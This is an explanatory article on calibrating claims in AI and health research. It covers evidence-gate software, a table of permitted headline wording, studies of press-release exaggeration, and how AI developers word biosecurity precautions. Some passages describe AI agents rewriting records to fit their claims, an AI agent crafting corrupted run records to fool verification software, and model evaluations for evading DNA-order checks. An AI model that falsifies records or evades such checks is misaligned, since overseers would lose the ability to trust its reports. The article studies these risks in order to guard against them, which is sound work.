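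Most of these labels describe how a result turned out rather than set a ceiling, but Dooskin did set one for that new set of tests. The company expected about 33 confident predictions and had calculated that it needed about 140 to confirm its claim, so it ruled out the label "confirmed" before collecting the data. It recorded the result in the ledger as inconclusive. The paper is openly a company's account of its own product, though it is somewhat reassuring that the ledger lists the company's failures.

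Staff who quote a number without its label break company policy, but no software stops them. The other systems also leave some steps to people.

| System | What code enforces | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Executable suite, Zhong and colleagues | Complete records, and tables built only from admitted rows | Marking rows for the paper and deciding what they may support |
| RAGWarrant, Krueger and colleagues | The approval rule, file integrity and a scan for forbidden wording | Declaring the evidence class and choosing the margin |
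| ProCARE, Fan and colleagues | Links from claims to evidence, and a match between claim type and design | Checking that the data description is right and the assumptions hold |
| EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues | Unchanged files, and the choice among prepared interpretations | Writing the interpretations and disclosing any amendments |
| Claims ledger, Dooskin | Nothing about wording | Labelling each number and quoting the label with it |
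| ResearchLoop, Xia and Wang (2026), in *RESEARCHLOOP* | The presence, content or digital fingerprint of required files | Writing the gates, setting each claim's scope and putting it in the paper |

### What happened when researchers removed a gate

ResearchLoop is for research that people do with AI agents. Before a claim can enter a paper, it must pass a gate, a short file that lists the evidence the claim requires. The software checks the list and records whether the claim is admitted, blocked or contradicted. Xia and Wang keep this record outside the agent's conversation, because an agent that controlled both the claim and the record could rewrite the record to fit the claim.

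The system was tested with the model Qwen3.6-27B on 16 tasks based on software-engineering research. Each task was to write an analysis of a folder of logs, settings and results. The model did every task three times with the full system and three times with each part removed. A script marked each claim in the analyses as supported or unsupported. Removing the evidence gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.41 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 10%. Removing a separate audit gate raised it by 5.82 points.

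The script counts a claim as "supported" if it refers to a file, table, metric or computation that exists in the folder. It would accept "version 2 doubled productivity (results.csv)" even if the file showed the opposite. No person checked the labels, so the experiment measured whether the model cited its evidence, not whether the evidence backed the claim. The full system also produced fewer claims than the simpler setups, and a gate that deleted every sentence would score a perfect 0%. A better test would have people judge whether each claim follows from the data and count the sound claims that the gate removed.

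Chance is another possible explanation. Xia and Wang report no significance test for removing the evidence gate. An analysis by task gave p = 0.081 for the larger difference of 8.43 points between the full system and an ordinary prompt. An earlier version of the experiment, with 225 runs, showed no effect of the gate, and Xia and Wang do not reconcile the two results. They had also corrected the script after finding that it counted introductory phrases as unsupported claims, especially in reports written without the gate.

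The study was a controlled comparison on fixed items, with no human researchers as subjects. A summary of its result can say, "On 16 set tasks, the share of Qwen3.6-27B's claims that cited no traceable evidence rose by 5.41 points after the evidence gate was removed, but the study did not test whether chance could explain the rise." The design does not support the broader claim that evidence gates make research more reliable.

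ResearchLoop's own record nevertheless accepts the claim that each of the three parts tested contributes "measurable value to claim quality". Xia and Wang are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they restrict their findings to the script's labels and warn that a traceable claim can still be scientifically weak. One of the gates they print shows how the stronger claim can pass. It checks only that three files exist: one describing the runs, one fixing the baselines and one containing audit labels. A study that found the opposite effect would produce these files too.

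### False labels and false records

The easiest way to defeat a gate is to give it the wrong information. In RAGWarrant, a team declares the evidence class in its test configuration file, so labelling a development run as a held-out test could raise its ceiling. ProCARE also relies on its description of the data. If that description treats the date of a prescription as the date a patient started taking the drug, the result can be wrong even if every later check passes.

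Deriving the ceiling from records makes this harder but not impossible. Suppose a study of 400 patients is described as assigning each one by a fair coin toss, but the log shows that 230 patients had access to the model and 170 did not. A split at least that uneven happens by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the harness should flag the study before treating it as randomised. The harness can also store the random seed, regenerate the assignment list and compare it with the record of who had access. These checks would not detect that a receptionist had given worried patients someone else's login.

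Kadu and colleagues tested how well their software detects false records. An outside AI agent, given the rules and sample records but not the code, designed corrupted versions of real runs. The software caught 25 of 39 and counted 12 as clean. It also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. A simple check of the raw logs caught only 4 of the corrupted ones, so the more elaborate checks were worth having. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the verdicts the agent expected, so the exact error rates are uncertain. In a separate test, they cut a record short before the agent had approved anything, and the software still counted the run as a success.

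### Causal meaning without causal verbs

A list of forbidden words such as "causes", "improves" and "boosts" is easy to build but also easy to evade. Neither "With version 2, teams ship in half the time" nor "Teams that switched to version 2 shipped 30% more code" contains any of them. The second may accurately describe an observed difference, but most readers will still take it as a reason to switch, just as Hernán expects them to read a cause into "association".

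One remedy is to have the author fill in the parts of the claim first and the harness compose the sentence from them, much as EnvOS selects prepared text. This works well for the main results, but a report written entirely this way would be tedious. Elsewhere, the gate can place a fixed line beside any observed comparison, such as "Teams chose whether to switch, so other differences between them may explain this result."

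A language model can also look for implied causation in free text, but agreement among a panel of models is not proof that they are right. In Dooskin's results, two different models predicting which web page would win agreed with each other far more often than with the real outcomes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.74 with each other and about 0.2 with the outcomes. A panel of 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Reading a sentence is a different task, but models with similar training could easily miss the same implications. An evaluator should therefore test the panel on sentences that people have already classified before relying on it.

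### Claims that shrink until they pass

The gate should usually lead authors to narrow their claims. Replacing "developers" with "these 400 tasks" makes the sentence match what the study measured. Narrowing becomes a problem when an author finds the narrower claim by searching through the results. If version 2 is no better than version 1 but the author tries 20 independent groups of tasks, such as short Python tasks or database tasks, at least one group will probably show a difference by chance. The author could then write "version 2 solved more of the short Python tasks", which names its population and outcome correctly and would pass a gate that checked only those two things.

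The locked plan lets the harness distinguish two kinds of narrowed claim. An author may always narrow a claim to everything the study measured. A claim about a subgroup or outcome that was not in the plan should carry the label "exploratory" and the number of alternatives the author tried. This number is a minimum, because the harness can count only the analyses run inside it.

ResearchLoop's main claim about itself, that it reduces unsupported claims, was narrowed more legitimately, because new evidence justified the change. The claim first failed its gate because there was no controlled study. Xia and Wang then ran one, and the gate admitted the claim with its scope limited to the script's labels. But the record keeps that limit in a separate field, and the sentence still says in general terms that ResearchLoop "lowers unsupported claim rate". Anyone who copies only the sentence loses the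 limit, so a gate should write the limit into the sentence.

### Sound claims that the gate refuses

A gate that is too strict can be nearly as harmful as one that is too lax. In a stress test on prepared cases, RAGWarrant's strict rules blocked 66% of the cases and approved none that had a recorded loss of quality. Rules based only on cost or speed approved every case, and quality fell in 25% of them. Krueger and colleagues did not measure how many of the blocked changes would have been harmless, which they name as a priority for future work.

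Even a modest error rate soon makes a sentence-checking gate a nuisance. Suppose 4 of a report's 40 claims go too far. A gate that catches 90% of the bad claims and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will raise about seven flags, half of them mistaken. Authors who see this every week will start to dismiss flags without reading them. The team should have a person review a sample of both accepted and refused sentences, and should publish both error rates with the gate.

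### Text edited outside the harness

Even a perfect gate checks only the text that passes through it. An editor may later shorten "raised the share of these 400 tasks solved" to "raised performance" in a word processor before publication. To catch such edits, the harness can give each approved sentence an identifier and a digital fingerprint, then compare the final document with its record and list every sentence that has changed. RAGWarrant runs its claim checks automatically on the files in its public code repository, which covers edits made there but not those made in a slide deck or sales email.

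People who never open the harness often write the titles and press coverage, so a company has to rely on a rule like Dooskin's, which covers sales material as well as papers. The harness can make the rule easier to follow by exporting each number as an image or block of text that includes the permitted sentence.

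## Writing the headline and deciding on weak evidence

People who write titles and press releases need rules they can apply without using the evaluation harness. Some medical journals already have rules about causal language. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, JAMA allows it only for randomised trials, and the New England Journal of Medicine does not allow it in observational studies. But a headline can also exaggerate whom a result applies to, what the researchers measured and how certain they are, and these rules don't cover that.

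### The four parts of a claim

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* writes a claim as

C = Claim(h, s, b, m),

where h is the hypothesis, s the strength of the claim, b its boundary (the people, tasks or conditions it covers) and m its modal status, such as possible, supported, demonstrated or discovered. One of its examples is the widely repeated claim that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, "discovered 43 new materials". The paper's replacement is that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and characterise target compounds over a short campaign. Whether any of them are new depends on corrected identification, checks for novelty and independent review. The hypothesis now concerns the workflow instead of the materials, the boundary is one campaign, and "discovered" has become "demonstrated".

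The paper gives "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated" as examples of both strength and modal status, so the two categories overlap. The scheme is easier to use if strength means the kind of relation claimed (a score, a difference or an effect) and modal status means how firmly the author asserts it.

Leaving out its terms for the scientific field and the evaluator, the paper's rule for correcting a claim is

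Cal(C, E) = Max(↓C ∩ L(E)).

Here ↓C contains the original claim and every weaker version of it, L(E) contains the claims that the evidence E supports, and Max gives the strongest claims that belong to both, of which there may be more than one. Suppose volunteers in a trial wrote two assigned reports faster with an AI assistant, and the draft headline is "Assistant saves office staff time". The writer could narrow the boundary ("Assistant saved volunteers time on two assigned reports") or soften the modal status ("Assistant may save office staff time"). The evidence supports both versions, and neither is stronger than the other. The paper leaves the choice to the conventions of each field. The narrower version is usually the better headline, because "may save time" was already true before the trial.

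### Permitted wording for each kind of evidence

The examples in the table concern an invented office assistant that drafts reports.

| Evidence | Verbs | Scope to name | Permitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, one system | scored, solved, answered | Version, items, grader | "Graders accepted version 4's report on 240 of 300 set briefs." | "Version 4 can write your reports." |
| Benchmark, two systems in one harness | raised or lowered the score | Both versions, items | "Replacing version 3 with version 4 raised the acceptance rate on these briefs from 74% to 80%." | "Version 4 makes offices more productive." |
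| People on set tasks, randomised | raised, cut, changed | People, tasks, comparison | "Access to version 4 cut the time volunteers took over two set reports." | "Version 4 shortens the working day." |
| Real use, no comparison | used, opened, reported, believed | Place, dates, who is in the record | "60% of this firm's staff used the assistant in May." | "60% of staff benefit from the assistant." |
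| Any observed comparison | had, took, was higher among | Who chose, and a rival explanation | "Teams that volunteered for the assistant sent out more reports, but they may have been busier already." | "Teams boost output with the assistant." |
| Real use, randomised | raised, cut, changed | Place, period, offer or use | "Offering the assistant from May to July raised the number of reports that teams at this firm sent out." | "AI raises productivity." |
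| Any comparison with an unclear result | did not detect | Outcome, and the largest effect the interval allows | "The trial did not detect a change in errors and could have missed a rise of 8 points." | "The assistant does not add errors." |

A headline needs more than a permitted verb. "The assistant cut writing time by a third" uses a verb from the third row but omits who was writing and what they wrote.

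### Three headlines rewritten

The draft headline for a benchmark is "New assistant writes better reports than professionals". Graders compared the assistant's report with a professional's for each of 300 briefs and preferred the assistant's for 174. The rewritten headline is "Graders preferred version 4's report to a professional's on 174 of 300 set briefs."

- "New assistant" becomes "version 4", because the result may not hold for the next version.
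- "Writes better reports" becomes "graders preferred", because nobody used the reports for anything. Graders may favour length or polish that a client would not want.
- "Than professionals" becomes "a professional's", because each brief had only one human report, and graders did not prefer the assistant's in the other 126 cases.
- "On 174 of 300 set briefs" is new. A set brief contains everything the writer needs, while a professional at work often has to find out what the client wants.

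The draft headline for a laboratory study was "AI makes office workers 50% more productive". Researchers had randomly assigned 160 volunteers to write two short reports with or without the assistant. Those with it took 24 minutes on average, and those without it took 36. The revised headline is "In a trial of 160 volunteers, access to version 4 of the assistant cut the average time to write two short reports by a third".

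- "AI" becomes "access to version 4", which is what the lottery assigned.
- "Makes" becomes "cut". Both verbs are causal, and the lottery supports a causal verb.
- "Office workers" becomes "160 volunteers", and "two short reports" names the tasks.
- "50% more productive" becomes "by a third". Both figures come from the same averages. Saving 12 of 36 minutes is a third, and 36 divided by 24 is 1.5, so the volunteers could write 50% more reports per hour. But the larger figure describes a worker who does nothing except write reports. If reports take up a tenth of the week, the saving frees about 3% of it.

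The next sentence of the announcement should give the quality of the reports, because people can also write faster by writing worse.

**Usage logs.** A company's draft headline is "AI assistant saves staff 9,000 hours a month". The company logged 18,000 conversations in May and assumed that each saved half an hour. The logs support a narrower headline, "Staff held 18,000 conversations with the assistant in May."

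- "Saves" becomes "held", because the logs have no comparison with work done without the assistant.
- "9,000 hours" becomes "18,000 conversations", the quantity in the logs. If each conversation saved 5 minutes, the total would be 1,500 hours. If each cost 2 minutes more than it saved, staff would have lost 600 hours.
- "A month" becomes "in May", because one month may not be typical.

A company that insists on the larger number can state it as a conditional: "If each conversation saved half an hour, staff saved 9,000 hours in May."

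### What a headline implies

A sentence can be accurate and still mislead. *The Calibration Turn* distinguishes the literal claim, which is the exact wording, from the implied claim, which is the stronger or broader one that readers take from a title, figure, abstract or press release. The evidence may support only the literal claim. For example, if a chart's axis starts at 76%, the bar for 80% is twice as tall as the bar for 78%, although both labels are correct.

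"State of the art" is the most common example in AI research. Oh reports that the phrase often appears in more than 30% of the abstracts at major AI conferences. Readers may take it to mean more than the highest average score. Researchers who study exaggeration face the same problem. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) titled their paper *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. "Following" means only "after", but many readers will conclude that the academic study caused the reduction.

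The paper recommends publishing each claim with a non-claim, a note of the stronger statement that the evidence does not support. For the laboratory study above, the non-claim could be "The trial did not measure output at work." To find out quickly which non-claim a headline needs, a writer can show a draft to a few colleagues and ask what they now believe about the product.

### How claims grow in the telling

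The best measurements of how claims grow stronger as they are reported come from health research. None of the studies below included coverage of AI, so applying their rates to AI headlines requires assuming that the rates are similar there.

Some of the growth in claims happens inside the scientific paper. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) rated 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. Three reviewers read each abstract and judged how strongly its main sentence implied that one thing caused another. The main linking word was a form of "associate" in 46% of abstracts and "cause" in under 1%, but the reviewers judged the causal implication moderate or strong in 52%. Of the 400 abstracts that recommended an action, 44.5% made a recommendation that required a stronger causal conclusion than the main sentence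 expressed.

The same review shows why a list of approved verbs is not enough. Of the 47 reviewers, 26 saw at least some causal meaning in "associate" on its own. The first two reviewers of each article agreed on the exact rating, on a four-point scale, only 35% of the time, compared with about 28% expected from random guessing with the same overall mix of ratings. Haber and colleagues conclude that authors should state what they are trying to estimate, and whether it is causal, instead of policing words, which is close to Hernán's objection. The scope and the rival explanation therefore matter more than the verb in the wording table.

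Press releases add further exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They rated causal wording on a seven-point scale whose upper steps run from "is associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Among releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The paper's abstract reports an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread because the share of exaggerated stories was 4.5 times as high, not 20 times.

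This comparison was observational, so a striking finding may have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. But journalists work from press releases, so the releases probably had at least some influence. Exaggeration also did not clearly increase coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

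An earlier review, *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared in social media* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018), examined the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015 and the 64 news articles about them. Reviewers considered the causal language too strong in 34% of the studies and 48% of the articles. The most-shared studies are not typical of health research, and the paper includes paired non-claims in a table of conclusions that readers should not draw from it, such as that academic institutions produce mostly weak or overstated evidence.

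*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing press releases would change the news. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of four suggestions: causal wording that matched the design of the study it described, a sentence on whether that design could show causation, both, or only a harmless synonym. The offices could refuse the suggestions. The researchers then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which release had received which suggestion.

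| Outcome in the news | With the suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% | 60% |
| Story comments on causation | 15% | 10% |

Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. Adams and colleagues also report much larger differences, such as 60% against 32% for headlines, when they sort releases by what they finally contained. They acknowledge that this comparison is correlational, since it does not use the random assignment. The randomised differences may be small because press offices were already writing carefully. In releases about observational studies, 82% of main claims were suitably cautious without the suggestion and 91% with it. A fair headline would be "Suggesting better wording to press offices slightly raised the share of news headlines that matched the evidence."

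In the trial, Adams and colleagues grouped "can cause" with direct causal statements, following earlier research on how readers interpret such phrases, so people writing about AI should not rely on "can" as a hedge. When a release included a statement about causation, only 20% of the news items repeated one. A limit that matters should therefore go in the main sentence, since most journalists will drop a separate caveat. On this evidence, companies need not expect to lose coverage by being careful, since 55% of releases attracted news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims.

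### Acting before causal evidence exists

Developers and governments often have to act before causal evidence exists. A company with a new model has to decide within weeks whether to restrict answers about dangerous biology. No one can run a randomized trial on real attackers, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues detected no effect on novices but could have missed a large one. One objection is therefore that forbidding the claim that the model helps attackers would leave no grounds to restrict it until too late.

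But an evidence ceiling limits what people assert, while a decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model would give attackers serious help, L the loss if it did so without safeguards, r the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and c their cost, including legitimate requests that they block. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p·r·L > c, or equivalently p > c/(r·L).

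Suppose that if a model gives attackers serious help, the expected loss is 200 times the cost of safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent half of it. They are then worthwhile if the probability of serious help is above 1%. A developer who puts it at 5% should add them, and should also tell the public that the model probably does not give attackers serious help. Others can dispute the 5%, which is a judgement, but the decision would change only if they showed that the probability was below 1%.

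Developers have worded some of these decisions carefully. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out web tasks for its user, as having "High" capability in biology. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* states that the company deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". In both statements "treat" describes what the company decided to do, so a journalist who shortens them to "Claude has CB-1 capabilities" is reporting a decision as if it were a finding.

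The evidence behind such a decision can be mixed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers several kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Kind of evidence | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, virology and computational-biology tasks, evading checks on DNA orders | Benchmark | How well the model performs these tasks |
| Red-teaming by experts | Expert judgement, with no comparison group | What experts obtained from the model and how dangerous they thought it |
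| Trials of help with acquiring biological weapons | Controlled-user, and causal if a lottery decided who had access | The effect of access on how participants did at the set task |

These tests are not field evidence and do not measure what attackers would achieve. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out enough uplift from Opus 4 to call for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and it applied them. That conclusion stays within the tests' evidence ceiling, but a claim that Opus 4 helps people build weapons would exceed it.

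Reassuring statements need at least as much care, because a developer may rely on them when deciding to leave out safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it considers Claude Sonnet 5's uplift of people who otherwise could not develop such weapons "to be limited", and noted some uncertainty in the same sentence. "We consider" rightly marks this claim about people as a judgement, but readers also need to know how much uplift would still count as limited.

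According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic used several human-run and automated evaluations at the higher threshold to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon, and concluded that it could not. Precaution can justify acting as though a dangerous capability is present, but it doesn't support the claim that one is absent. To support that claim, evaluators need tests that would probably have revealed the capability if the model had it, and the announcement should name those tests.

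Medical guidelines show how easily the two kinds of statement get mixed up. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) examined 300 statements from diabetes guidelines. Of the 114 that made a causal claim, 27% made a stronger one than any study they cited. Of 83 recommendations, 35% depended on a stronger causal claim than any of the sampled statements supporting them made. A statement that goes further than each of its sources is usually an overstatement, although several weak studies may together support it. A recommendation that goes further than its supporting statements may be reasonable if delay is harmful and the treatment is cheap and safe. Wang and colleagues accept that some of these jumps are inevitable but want guideline authors to justify them. An AI developer can justify one in two sentences: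 "We are restricting these answers now. Our tests did not show that the model would help a novice, but they could not rule it out."

### A checklist for someone else's headline

1. **Whom or what did the researchers measure?** If they measured only a model's outputs, reject any claim about patients, workers or students.
2. **What was the comparison, and who decided which side each person was on?** If people chose for themselves, look for another difference between the groups.
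3. **Does the sentence name the version, the people, the task and the period?** Add whatever is missing and see whether the claim still sounds impressive.
4. **Did anyone measure the outcome in the headline?** Hours saved, productivity and safety often come from multiplying something else by an assumption.
5. **How large is the effect, and what does its interval include?** "No effect" needs an interval that excludes every effect that would matter.
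6. **What would a hurried reader conclude that the words do not state?** Judge the evidence for that claim too.
7. **Is this a finding or a decision?** A precaution can be wise on weak evidence, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.
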